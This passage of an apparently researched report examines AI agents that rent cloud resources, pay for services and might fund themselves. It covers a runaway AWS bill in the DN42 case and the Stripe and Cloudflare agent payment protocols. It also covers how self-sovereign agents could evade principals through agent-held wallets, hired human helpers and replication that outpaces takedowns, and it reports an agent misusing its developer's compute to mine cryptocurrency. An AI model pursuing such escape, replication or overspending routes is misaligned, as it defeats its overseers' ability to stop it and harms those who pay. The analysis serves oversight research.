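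Another test used parts of two programming agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and a broker that started containers on a local machine. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorized start. No model chose the actions, and the researchers rented no cloud machines and made no payments. The checks took a median of about two milliseconds per complete case, excluding the time to contact a provider or write to disk.

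The proofs rest on 11 assumptions. The most demanding is that the agent acquires every resource, and uses whatever it gets, only through the broker. Programming agents do not normally work this way. The agent in the bicycle example runs the database company's program from a terminal, and it could send a request to AWS the same way. Zhu and Wang exclude terminal commands and direct network access from their tests. To meet the assumption, the developer would have to keep all cloud credentials away from the terminal and block every other route to a provider, including free sign-ups that need no credential. That would make the agent safer but less useful for the work people usually give it.

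Other assumptions depend on the provider. The broker needs truthful information about each resource and must be able to detect when two accounts belong to the same controller. It must also use up each permit at the same moment as the action it allows, so that nothing can change in between. Zhu and Wang checked 32 extracts from public specifications and from *RepliBench* for the 39 pieces of information their broker needs. The information was unavailable in 1,230 of the 1,248 combinations, and no extract supplied all 39 pieces. A working version would probably need custom software for each provider.

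### A $6,531 bill for a network scan

The most detailed account of an agent running up a cloud bill concerns DN42, a network where hobbyists practice the technology that connects large internet providers. On May 9, 2026, an agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. According to Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), the agent said it had a deadline because the AWS key from its operator would expire the following week.

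The operator had given the agent full access to AWS. InfoQ reports that the agent set up five machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers, which spread traffic between machines, and small programs that AWS runs on demand. Community members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have handled the work. The agent described its setup in a CloudFormation template, a file from which AWS can build a group of resources, and deployed it repeatedly. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

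The size of the bill fits the explanation that the agent made duplicates. Machines of this type rent for roughly $2.15 an hour, so five cost about $260 a day. The charge was about 25 times that, so the rest must have come from more copies or from other services such as the load balancers. The software vendor Waxell reports that the operator also blamed repeated deployments. It adds that outsiders cannot easily check the original messages, so the story depends on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements.

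The operator had authorized the task and supplied the credential, so the agent had not broken into anything, but nobody had approved the scale. The permission check could not catch this because the agent had permission to do everything. The billing system was too slow, since AWS's billing data can lag by 24 hours and its budget alerts use the same data. CloudTrail, AWS's log of operations, records when a machine starts within minutes, so an alert based on the log could have reached the operator much earlier.

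InfoQ recommends giving agents a separate account with a policy that blocks large machines, and argues that existing controls would have stopped the spending in the DN42 case. Such a policy would have blocked the five large machines in that case, but an agent that keeps deploying a template can still run up a bill with small ones, so the account would also need a low quota.

Other large bills came from using models and online services, without new machines. In *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, Churchill (2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial company's agent got stuck trying to fix a damaged record and spent about $50,000 in under an hour. That is over $3 for each of the 15,000 calls, which is a lot for a single model request. Jacobs reports in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* that Amazon took five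 months to notice that a project using Claude was 860% over budget.

### Resources that outlive their task

A harness can end its loop without deleting the resources the agent created. The agent may have started a database for a test and left it behind when the test failed, or a crash may have ended the session before the cleanup. If the agent deployed a template twice, it may delete one copy and report that it has finished. The resources remain because the cloud company can't tell that the task is over.

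Owners usually find leftover resources by comparing what is in the account with what they expect to be there. Tags, which are labels that record who created a resource and for which task, make this easier. If the developer's agent tags each machine with the name of its session, she can later search for machines whose session has ended. Logs show which key created a resource, and usage figures show whether anything still connects to it. *AWS Bill Shock Preventer* (Jamison, 2026) describes an agent offered by AWS that looks for idle resources, untagged resources and missing budget alerts, then writes the cleanup commands.

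Leftover keys are harder to find than leftover machines because they usually cost nothing, so they don't show up on the monthly bill. A forgotten key may go unnoticed until someone misuses it. To find leftover keys, the owner has to list the account's keys and check when each was last used.

Deleting cloud resources that look unused is risky, because a database that nobody has used for three weeks may hold records for the end of the month. Fortune (2026) reports that a programmer named Grigorev lost live data after he let an agent make and carry out changes without checking them. He recovered the data with help from AWS. An agent that can delete leftovers can also delete live data by mistake, so it is safer for a person to approve its list of deletions first.

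Quotas and expiry dates limit the damage from leftovers in different ways. If an account can use at most Q virtual processors at once, each costs p dollars an hour, and the machines run for T hours, the most they can cost is

Q × p × T.

The five machines in the DN42 case had 240 processors between them, and each processor cost about 4.5 cents an hour. A quota of 240 processors would have limited the cost of a day's use to 240 × $0.045 × 24, or about $260, no matter how often the agent deployed its template. But a quota doesn't limit the total over time, and running the same machines for 30 days would cost about $7,800. It also covers only one kind of resource in one region, so an agent could still spend money on databases, network traffic or calls to a model. The security company Forcepoint, in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, recommends separate budgets for each key,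 user and team, and circuit breakers that halt runaway work automatically. Almost no quota would prevent an agent from launching one small machine with an administrator's identity.

When a key expires, the machines it started keep running. The DN42 agent's key had about a week left, far longer than it took to run up the bill. If nobody had noticed before the key expired, the machines would have stayed on and the agent could no longer have used that key to shut them down.

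An expiry date on the machine itself does limit the charges. AWS can run a scheduled job that deletes every machine whose date has passed. This works well for tests, but the reminder server has to run for as long as the workshop takes bookings, so somebody must keep extending its date. If the developer does this, she regularly has to decide whether she still needs the server. If she lets the agent do it, the server will keep running until the agent stops extending the date or she cancels the agent's access.

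## How agents open accounts, pay and might earn

The developer in the bicycle example already had accounts with the companies her agent used. When an agent needs a service from a new company, someone has to open an account, identify the customer and provide a payment method. Sign-up pages are designed for people using web browsers, and many agents get stuck on them. Since April 2026, Cloudflare and the payment company Stripe have let agents do most of this work.

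### The Cloudflare and Stripe protocol

Suppose the developer wants to host the booking site on its own domain (web address) at Cloudflare, where she has never had an account. She installs Stripe's command-line program with an add-on called Stripe Projects, signs in to Stripe, starts a project and asks her agent to publish the site. Cloudflare designed the rest of the process with Stripe and launched it on April 30. Cloudflare (2026) divides it into discovery, authorization and payment.

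For discovery, the agent runs a command that lists the services on offer, and it picks domain registration. It runs a second command to add that service, which starts the authorization. The developer is signed in to Stripe, so Stripe vouches for her identity. Cloudflare finds no account under her email address, so it creates one and returns an API token, which Stripe's program stores for the agent to use. If she already had an account, Cloudflare would ask her to approve access on a web page.

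For payment, Stripe sends Cloudflare a token that stands in for the developer's card. Cloudflare can charge the token, but the agent never sees the card number. According to Search Engine Journal's *Stripe Projects Opens Cloud Infrastructure Buying To AI Agents*, each token works with only one vendor, up to a set amount and for a set time. The agent can then buy the domain, start a subscription and publish the site.

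The developer still has to sign in to Stripe, add a payment method if she has none on file, and accept Cloudflare's terms of service. Accepting the terms may require very little of her. Under Stripe's terms for Projects (2026), a user's decision to add a service counts as accepting that provider's terms as shown at the time, and the agent runs the command.

By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider, though Kernel, which rents out cloud browsers, tells its customers that the default is often $50. According to the database company Prisma, Stripe enforces the limit on the token itself. Subscriptions and extra usage both count toward the limit, and an upgrade that would exceed it fails before anything changes. This limit is much safer than AWS's budget alerts, which came too late in the DN42 case.

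The limit applies to each provider separately. Stripe Projects later grew to 49 providers, as Banna reports in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, so an agent that used all of them could spend $4,900 a month at $100 each. The developer can set a lower limit, either overall or for a single provider, with a one-line command given in Stripe's *projects billing*. The agent uses the same command-line program, and Stripe's description of the command mentions no separate approval, so an agent may be able to raise its own limit. A careful developer would have the harness block that command.

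Stripe's terms make the developer responsible for everything the agent buys, as if she had bought it herself, even if she never authorized the purchase or the model hallucinated a reason for it. The only exception is a technical error by Stripe. The terms also leave it to her to end the agent's authority, though Stripe can suspend her access at any time and for any reason.

The five questions from the bicycle example therefore have much the same answers as before. The developer is the principal, and she owns the new account and can close it. The agent does more of the paperwork, but in her name.

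### An account that lasts an hour

Since June 19, 2026, an agent with no Cloudflare credential has been able to publish a small program by adding `--temporary` to the usual command, according to Cloudflare's *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (2026). The agent does not need to know about this option in advance, because the command-line tool suggests it when an attempt without a login fails. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque explain in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that nobody is watching a background agent, so a sign-up page that needs a browser stops it, and it may publish somewhere else instead.

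The agent receives a working account, a token and a link. A person who opens the link within 60 minutes and signs in can take over the account and keep everything in it. Otherwise, Cloudflare deletes the account.

Cloudflare asks the computer to do a calculation instead of checking identity. Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* describes a chain of hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, in which each step needs the result of the one before. The example in the documentation has 8,000 segments of 2,000 hashes each, or 16 million in total. This should take an ordinary computer seconds, so it barely slows an honest agent opening one account, but opening thousands takes much more computing time. Cloudflare also limits how often anyone can create such accounts, but neither measure identifies who is creating them.

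When an account expires, the agent can run the command again to get a new one. An agent could probably keep a small website online this way for some time without a principal or money, though the address would change and the rate limit might stop it. It could not run a language model there, because a temporary account allows one database of up to 100 megabytes and no GPUs. The model would have to run somewhere else, and someone would have to pay for that.

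### Who is identified, who is liable and who can stop a payment

Other ways of paying depend less on a signed-in customer. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the buyer signs a digital mandate that states what the agent may buy. The seller and the payment company can check the signature, and the signed mandate serves as evidence if someone later disputes the purchase. The payment can still be made by card.

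x402 takes its name from 402, the web's long-unused code for "payment required". An agent requests a paid service, and the server answers with a price and an address. The agent signs a transfer, usually in a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency whose issuer aims to keep it at one dollar), and repeats the request with the signature attached. The server checks the payment and delivers. The agent needs no account with the seller.

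The agent needs a cryptocurrency wallet, which is essentially a secret key that controls a balance on a public ledger. Whoever has the key can spend the money, and software can hold a key as easily as a person can.

| Method | Who is identified | Who is liable | Who can stop payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe Projects | The person signed in to Stripe | That person, even for the agent's mistakes | That person, her bank, Stripe or the provider |
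| AP2 | The person who signed the mandate | Depends on the mandate and the rules of the card or other payment method | The signer, or the company that handles the payment |
| x402 | A wallet address, unless the seller asks for more | Whoever the law can connect to the wallet | Whoever holds the key, until the agent has signed |
| Wallet whose key only the agent has | Nobody | Its developer or operator, if anyone can find them | For some coins, the issuer; for others, nobody |

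In the last row, an agent could escape the control of its principal. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can disable a wallet at the protocol level. Stablecoins, however, have issuers, and Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the coins at any address. An agent that wants a stable balance has to accept this risk. It could avoid the risk by holding bitcoin, but bitcoin's price can fall by a tenth in a day.

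Liability is also less settled than the table suggests. Courts today look for a person or company behind the software. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a judge let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developers. Harm becomes harder to trace to anyone if an agent has changed its own code for a year after its developer lost interest. Qu and colleagues suggest attaching legal duties to the agent's money, so that a court could freeze or seize it, while keeping the people who launched or profited from the agent liable. Morrison (2026), in *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals*, drafts a scheme that would let an agent with no owner register itself and become eligible for certain payments, but this is one person's proposal, not a recognized standard.

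Established payment companies are moving toward delegating more to agents while keeping a person in charge. According to The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents*, agents can now pay a company's invoices and move money between its accounts, and the company decides which transfers need a person's approval. The article's example is Kubrio, a one-man business whose founder plans to let his agent pay contractors but will approve every payment himself.

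### Identity checks at the companies that rent out computers

To keep itself running, an agent would need a rented computer and either a hosted model or enough GPUs to run its own.

Large cloud companies such as Amazon ask new customers for a payment card and a phone number that they can verify. Stripe Projects relies on the identity behind the Stripe account, and its terms exclude minors, people under sanctions and anyone Stripe has banned. The terms also require true information and let Stripe verify the customer's identity. AISI's *RepliBench* tests whether agents can get past such checks.

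Conway Cloud rents out Linux servers and access to models for stablecoins, with no account or identity check, according to Christopher's *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (2026). He adds that nobody has verified whether it can do this at meaningful scale. Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter and AI/ML API as hosted-model services that accept cryptocurrency. Stripe is buying OpenRouter for $7 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Stripe’s OpenRouter Deal Turns AI Spend Into New Treasury Lever* (2026), so OpenRouter may not stay outside the ordinary payment system.

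Identity checks can be a weaker barrier than they seem, because they establish only who opened the account, and anyone with the credential can use it afterward. An agent acting alone would have to forge a document or find a seller that doesn't check identity, but a willing human helper could pass the check and give the agent the key. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a website where agents can already hire people for tasks in the physical world, and an agent could plausibly hire a person to open accounts too.

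### The self-sovereign agent

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and manages the resources for its own operation, and acts through digital interfaces without needing people to keep it going. It has four properties:

- **Operational independence.** It can use tools, run programs and deal with online services without a person overseeing it in real time.
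- **Resource autonomy.** It can obtain and spend enough money, computing power and paid services to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence.** It can move or copy itself between providers, so that no single company or person can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability.** It can change its strategies and tools when its circumstances change.

Three mechanisms would produce these properties. The first is economic self-sustainment, in which the agent sells work or trades in markets until its income covers its bills. The second is distributed persistence, in which the agent spends part of that income on new machines and starts copies of itself on them, so that losing one machine matters little. The third is adaptive self-modification, in which the agent proposes a change to its own code or strategy, tests it, deploys it and reverses it if results get worse.

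The paper arranges these in four levels. The agent in the bicycle example is at level 1, where a person supplies the accounts and the agent stops when she cancels them. At level 2, an agent controls its own money and covers its own costs, but it still runs on one host, which can switch it off however much money the agent has. A level 3 agent starts copies faster than others can take them down. Level 4 adds the ability to adapt when providers change their rules. The levels usefully separate paying from copying, since an agent could pay its own server bill for years and never copy itself.

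An agent's copies could hold their earnings in three ways. If each copy has its own wallet, the developer gives up profit and control. If all the copies share one wallet, the developer could restrain them by withdrawing the money. In a mixed arrangement, each copy keeps what it needs and pays part of its surplus into a wallet it shares with the developer. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer the last two arrangements at first, because developers profit from them. If they're right, the payments of early self-funded agents would be traceable to a person.

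### Agents said to pay for their own hosting

Conway's Automaton, created by Sigil and released in February 2026, is an open-source template for an AI agent that pays for its own compute. The program wakes at regular intervals, checks its wallet and looks for work. It cuts its spending when the balance runs low and stops running when the balance reaches zero.

The most concrete account of an agent running on Conway Cloud is Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent*, which is presented as the work of an agent named Fortune Cat. After more than 230 hours, the agent had a balance of about $7.61. It had switched to a cheaper model, which reportedly cut its model costs by about 90%. It had also started 371 worker agents, roughly one every 37 minutes, but all of them had stopped running. The article attributes this to network problems, timeouts and workers that began with too little money.

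The article lists ways of earning that "actually work", with tips for articles at the top, and ends with a wallet address for tips. But it gives no figure for the agent's income or starting balance, so the $7.61 could be what is left of a larger deposit by the owner. It also describes sending distress signals when the balance falls below ten cents, which makes most sense if somebody might top it up. Nobody outside appears to have checked the wallet or whether an agent wrote the text.

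Sigil reported buying more servers for Conway Cloud as it expanded. This is normal for a new business, but it means the prices agents pay may not cover the full cost of the machines.

Older projects did make money, mostly through cryptocurrency. Truth Terminal is a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and a BBC headline in 2025 called it a crypto millionaire. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, lets agents reproduce and compete with each other in a shared environment. Qu and colleagues observe that most such projects depend on a single source of money, typically issuing "meme coins", which are tokens based on little more than a joke or a story that people buy in the hope that others will pay more later. This can make an agent rich for a while, but few tokens in each wave of interest hold their price, and the income is little evidence that the agent can sell useful work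 month after month.

Companies that sell services to such agents have announced examples too. EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* presents Sovra, a cartoonist agent the company built, as proof that agents already earn and pay their own bills. Autonomys' *An AI Agent That Manages Its Own Compute and Remembers Itself* describes a proof of concept by the team behind Secret Network, a blockchain. Neither example comes with independently checked accounts of income and costs.

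The best figure for an agent's ordinary income comes from a LinkedIn post by a man named Benavides, which Qu and colleagues cite. His agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Qu and colleagues do not give the agent's costs, but they report that MiniMax M2.5, the model Fortune Cat uses, costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. At that price, a week of continuous work would cost about $168 and leave a profit of about $32. So a cheap agent might cover its costs, at least for a week and using a person's accounts. No case here shows an agent doing so for months without an owner's money or a speculative token.

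### The break-even and growth conditions

As before, *r* is daily income, here for one replica and after fees and refunds, and *c* is the daily running cost. The replica can sustain itself if *r* is greater than *c*. Qu and colleagues state the same condition but split the cost into model use, tools, cloud computing, transaction fees and failed attempts, which count because an agent that needs four tries to finish a job pays for all four and is paid once.

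Growth requires more. Let *k* be the cost of starting another replica, and λ the share of replicas that others shut down each day. If there are *N* replicas and they save everything they earn, they have *N*(*r* − *c*) to spend each day. This pays for *N*(*r* − *c*)/*k* new replicas, while shutdowns remove λ*N*. The population therefore changes each day by

N × [(r − c)/k − λ],

which is positive only if

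(r − c)/k > λ.

A replica lasts 1/λ days on average before someone shuts it down, so to meet the condition it has to save at least the price of one successor in that time.

A replica that runs a large open-weight model on eight GPUs would cost $16 an hour if each GPU rented for $2 an hour. That comes to $384 a day and $11,520 for 30 days. Rents vary a good deal with the chip and the provider, and every extra dollar on the hourly price of a GPU adds $5,760 to the 30-day bill. At the $30 an hour used earlier for a whole GPU machine, the 30-day bill would be $21,600.

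Suppose the replica earns $500 a day, which leaves a surplus of $116. If a new replica earns nothing in its first week, its rent for that week is $2,688, and failed sign-ups and other expenses bring *k* to $3,000. Each replica can then pay for a successor about every 26 days. If others shut down 2% of replicas a day, the population grows by about 1.9% a day and doubles in a little over five weeks. If a replica lasts only two weeks on average, the population shrinks, even though each replica makes a profit after its first week.

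These formulas assume that money is the only limit on new replicas. If each replica also needs a verified account, and accounts are hard to get, the replicas may have plenty of money but be unable to spend it on making more. The formulas also treat *r* as fixed, although the thousandth replica selling the same service will surely earn less than the first.

An agent that uses a hosted model can break even far more easily. At MiniMax's price of $1 an hour, it needs to earn $24 a day instead of $384. But the model provider can cut off every copy, as was also true in ARC's test of GPT-4.

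### Could an agent earn this much?

A machine with eight GPUs can serve many conversations at once, so a single agent would not have to earn the full $384 a day. If forty agents shared the machine, each would have to earn $9.60 a day. Fourteen blogs like the one Benavides described would cover the rent if each earned as much as his, but that is doubtful because they would compete for the same readers.

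Qu and colleagues argue that an agent only has to find some narrow kind of work that pays, rather than be good at everything, and that it can wait between jobs. They think programming is the likeliest field, because much of it comes in separate pieces that tests can check. Costs are also falling, so work that loses money this year may be profitable next year. The main evidence they cite against their view is the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects on which the best agents succeeded only 2.5% of the time. That result dates from 2025, and models have improved so much since then that it is now weak evidence.

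Competition seems a better reason for doubt. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay on self-sovereign agents, predicts that agents doing online piecework will bid the price down until they earn only a subsistence income. The growth condition makes it possible to say who would lose. Rearranged, it reads

r > c + λk.

A lawful company that sells the same work with the same model on the same machines has to cover only *c*, or $384 a day, because nobody shuts its machines down. Replicas that last two weeks on average also have to cover the cost of replacing themselves, which adds $3,000/14, or about $214 a day, and brings their total to nearly $600. If the market price settles between those amounts, the company makes a profit and the replicas die out, however capable they are. This argument doesn't depend on models being weak, so it should hold up better than the freelance results as models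 improve.

Fraud controls and identity checks affect the other terms. A marketplace that closes suspicious accounts lowers *r*, and a cloud company that detects replicas and shuts them down raises λ. If a marketplace holds a new seller's payments for two weeks, a replica needs $5,376 for rent before its first payout. On the figures above, it would then take about seven weeks to save for a successor, instead of 26 days. Small rules can also limit what agents can do. Tiphis reports that the website where Fortune Cat publishes allows two articles a day and bans accounts that post more.

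Crime avoids some of this because lawful companies don't compete for it. The essay in Hyperdimensional predicts that many self-funded agents will turn to theft and extortion for that reason. An agent could also bring *c* close to zero by stealing computing, either by breaking into other people's machines or by misusing its developer's, as the experimental agent ROME did to mine cryptocurrency. But victims and the police look for criminals, so λ would rise. Whether crime pays better overall depends on how fast defenders find the machines, and nobody has good figures for that.

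The essay opposes a complete ban on self-sovereign agents, arguing that a ban would push all of them toward crime. It proposes permanent identifiers for agents, so that companies could refuse to deal with those known to have broken the law and freeze their money. The identifiers would help only if most sellers of computing asked for them. Qu and colleagues think control by large providers affects how common such agents are but cannot prevent them altogether, because an agent can always move to a provider with looser rules.

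A determined sponsor could get around most of these obstacles. The essayist reports having met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Such a person could pass the identity checks, pay the first year's rent and cover the losses while the agents looked for work. The agents would look self-sufficient to outsiders, and only their financial records would show that the sponsor was funding them.

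## How much provisioning agents already do

Agents that pay their own bills are still few enough to discuss individually, but agents that set up resources on a customer's account are common, and several companies publish figures about them. By these figures, agents create most new databases at one provider and start most deployments (publishing a new version of a website or program) at another. The companies publish much less about servers, keys and accounts. Most of these companies also sell products to people who use agents, so they benefit from reporting high numbers.

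### Databases at Neon

Neon is a service that lets a program create a database with a single request. Databricks, which sells software for managing company data, bought Neon for $1 billion in May 2025, according to TechTarget's *Databricks launches PostgreSQL Lakebase to aid AI developers*. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* reports that agents created 0.1% of new databases on Neon in October 2023 and 80% in October 2025. Their share of new database branches rose from 0.1% to 97% over the same two years. A branch is an isolated copy of a database where an agent can test changes without affecting the original.

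In its list of key findings, Databricks shortens the first result to "80% of databases are built by AI agents", but the data cover only Neon. Neon had more than 18,000 customers when Databricks bought it, according to the investment research firm Sacra. One of them was Replit, whose own agent builds applications for its users. If a company like this creates a database for every application its users request, it can greatly raise agents' share even if other companies don't change how they work. Retool alone, which makes tools for building business software, has more than a million databases on Lakebase (Retool, 2026).

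Most of the increase seems to have happened within a few months. In October 2024, agents' shares of databases and branches were both under 30%. Sacra puts the share of databases above 80% by May 2025. If Sacra and Databricks count databases the same way, that share barely changed between May and October 2025.

In June 2026, Databricks (2026) reported 12 million database launches a day on Lakebase for thousands of customers. This total covers all launches, whoever started them, and may include restarts of existing databases. Even 10,000 customers would average 1,200 launches a day each, so software must be starting nearly all of them, but much of that software could be ordinary programs with no language model.

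The shares also count every database created, whether or not it stays in use. Suppose agents create 80 databases and people create 20, and a month later 4 of the agents' and 18 of the people's are still in use. Agents then created 80% of the databases but only 18% of those still in use. These numbers are invented, but Databricks does describe branches as ephemeral. The company's methodology section does not explain how it distinguishes an agent from a person's script that uses the same commands.

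### Deployments at Vercel

Vercel hosts websites and sells tools for building AI applications. On June 17, 2026, it announced that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from under 3% six months earlier. The announcement doesn't give the number of deployments, so agents may have taken over deployments that people used to start, added new ones, or both. If people had kept deploying at the same rate, agents would have needed to start at least 32 times as many deployments as before to reach half.

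Agents trigger deployments with very different degrees of independence. The developer in the bicycle example asked for a public website, and her agent ran the command that published it. Vercel would presumably count that deployment the same way as one an agent started on its own initiative. An agent that publishes a broken site and then a corrected version makes two deployments, so agents could account for most deployments without publishing most websites.

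Vercel made the announcement at its annual conference, where it also introduced a framework for building agents and a service that gives them short-lived keys. The rise is probably real, since Vercel can easily count its own deployments, but it chose which statistic to publish and when.

### Code on GitHub

GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, has more than 225 million developers, so its figures cover a much broader population. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese summary of GitHub's annual report, reports that 17% of pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project's code) began as an agent's draft in March 2026, and over 40% did in September. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. GitHub left out spam, its own staff and accounts it could identify as bots.

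As a rough estimate from these figures, agents seem to be adding to other work rather than replacing it. In March, agents started about 18 million pull requests. If that was 17% of the total, there were about 90 million others. If the number of others had stayed the same in September, agents' share would have been 55%. At a share near 40%, the others would have grown to about 165 million, although some of that growth may also have come from agents that GitHub did not detect.

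A pull request often uses computing power indirectly, by starting automatic tests. Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* reports that GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for such jobs, ran 3.26 billion times in September, more than four times as often as a year earlier. That count includes runs that agents did not cause. GitHub also added 4 million processor cores during 2026 to handle the extra code, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026). GitHub bought this capacity itself, so agents can cause a great deal of provisioning that other parties carry out.

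*Agentic Much?* (2026), a research paper from outside the companies, searched 129,134 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, such as commits (saved changes) that name an agent as co-author. It estimated that between 15.85% and 22.60% of the projects had adopted one. This is lower than GitHub's figure partly because it comes from an earlier period and partly because it counts projects. A busy project where agents write most of the code may produce thousands of pull requests but counts only once.

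GitHub's own data give a much smaller number with a different denominator. @IT reports that GitHub sorted a sample of public projects by industry and looked for pull requests created by agents. The rate was highest in construction, at about 9%, and under 3% in health care, mining and agriculture. The sample excludes private code and includes projects created as far back as 2022, years before coding agents became common.

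### Multi-agent systems and model use

Databricks also reports that use of multi-agent systems grew by 327% from July to October 2025. It had launched Supervisor Agent, its tool for building these systems, in July. Use is very low in a product's first month, so large percentage growth from that point is normal for any product that finds customers. By October, Supervisor Agent accounted for 37% of the use of Agent Bricks, the product line it belongs to.

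It's unclear whether the 327% refers to customers or systems. The methodology section measures usage by active customers, but the chart of Agent Bricks counts agents. Either way, companies design these systems around one agent that coordinates the others, so the figure does not show how often a model decides by itself to start a sub-agent, as models in Claude Code and Codex can.

The data come from more than 20,000 Databricks customers, including over 60% of the 500 largest American companies. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) says they can't be statistically generalized to all companies, though Databricks' Craig Wiley considers them broadly meaningful. His view seems fair for large companies with data teams, but not for the many small firms that Databricks doesn't serve. Databricks also cites a much lower estimate,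 apparently from MIT Technology Review, that only 19% of organizations have deployed agents, mostly to a limited extent.

In Databricks' data, the share of companies that use three or more model families, such as GPT, Claude and Llama, rose from 36% in July 2025 to 59% in October. But a company may choose a different model for each product, so this does not show that agents are calling additional models on their own.

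Traffic through Vercel's AI Gateway, which forwards requests to many companies' models, grew from roughly 2 trillion tokens a month to 20 trillion in the six months to June 2026. Sumner's agents used about 79 billion tokens to rewrite Bun. If Vercel counts cached tokens as Sumner does, about 250 projects of that size would account for a month of the gateway's traffic at the June level. Millions of short chats that start no agents could also produce the same total.

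Token counts are a poor guide to spending too. In August, open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens but accounted for 14% of the spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. On average, a token from an open-weight model cost about an eighth as much as one from a closed model. Open-weight models' share of tokens was 13% in April, but the rise since then does not mean that more agents hold their own weights, because a model reached through a gateway runs on some company's servers.

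### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic reported how many agents it uses for its own research and engineering. At any given moment in August, its main internal platform was running about 30,000 of them. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* carries the Reuters report. The figure is a snapshot, so it does not reveal how many agents Anthropic started during the month. If *N* agents run at once and each lasts *L* days on average, the number started each day is

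N/L.

If the average agent lasted a day, Anthropic would have started 30,000 a day, or 930,000 over the month. If it lasted an hour, the total would be about 22 million. An article could report either total as the size of the company's AI workforce, even though only 30,000 agents were working at a time.

According to Anthropic, software screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, which comes to at least 21,000 blocked actions, or nearly 700 a day. CNA does not break these down by type, so they could range from harmless commands that looked suspicious to attempts to use a forbidden credential. If all the decisions came from the main platform, each of the 30,000 agents averaged one about every 80 seconds, which is plausible for agents that spend most of their time working.

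The figure also doesn't show who started each agent or what the agents provisioned. If an engineer launched one agent that started a hundred more, the count would include all of them. The agents presumably run code on computers that Anthropic already has, so the 30,000 may not have opened or rented anything new.

Outsiders have had limited success in filling such gaps. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help competitors. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, says that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on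 patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Most evidence on provisioning also depends on such releases.

### How closely people supervise agents

Counts of databases and deployments do not show whether a person approved them. The most detailed evidence on approval comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026. The company had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers of its public API. It also studied sessions in Claude Code, where it can follow an agent's work from start to finish.

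In the API sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The share with a person involved fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, partly because approving every step of a long job is impractical. Setting up a working application usually takes many steps, so the share for provisioning may be closer to 67%.

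The 0.8% figure is a poor guide to the cost of what agents create. Creating a database by mistake would probably count as reversible, because the agent can delete it, but the owner still has to pay for the hours it ran. The runaway deployments in the DN42 case were also reversible in this sense.

Sampling by tool call also makes provisioning look less common than it is. Suppose an agent edits files 199 times and then starts one server. If every session followed this pattern, agents would start a server in every session, but server starts would make up only about 0.5% of a random sample of calls. Anthropic warns that sampling by call overrepresents long programming sessions. It cannot correct for this in its API data because it has no reliable way to group customers' calls into sessions.

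The Claude Code data come closest to directly measuring agents' need for credentials. Anthropic used 500,000 completed turns to work out why Claude stopped on its own. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) In 12% of these stops, Claude was requesting a missing credential, token or other access, and in 11% it was seeking approval before acting. Agents thus often lack access they need and ask for it. But the 12% is a share of stops, so it leaves out cases where an agent found another key and carried on. The data therefore cannot show how often agents ask for access compared with how often they get it without asking.

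People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupted more often too, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is a reasonable way to supervise coding, where a user can undo a bad edit, but it works less well for purchases, because the user may step in after the agent has spent the money.

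Both percentages are probably out of date. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time of the study, but recent versions start terminal sessions in auto mode. Many users keep the default, so manual approval has likely become less common.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand ran for over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. A database or website usually has to last longer than that to be useful, so even if someone closely supervises every turn, a resource may spend nearly all of its lifetime with no agent working on it and nobody checking it.

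The study found some activity closer to self-funding. One group of tool calls was for trading cryptocurrency for profit, and it scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or who kept the profits. Another group involved hidden code for stealing API keys, and Anthropic believes many such cases were tests.

### The figures against the five questions

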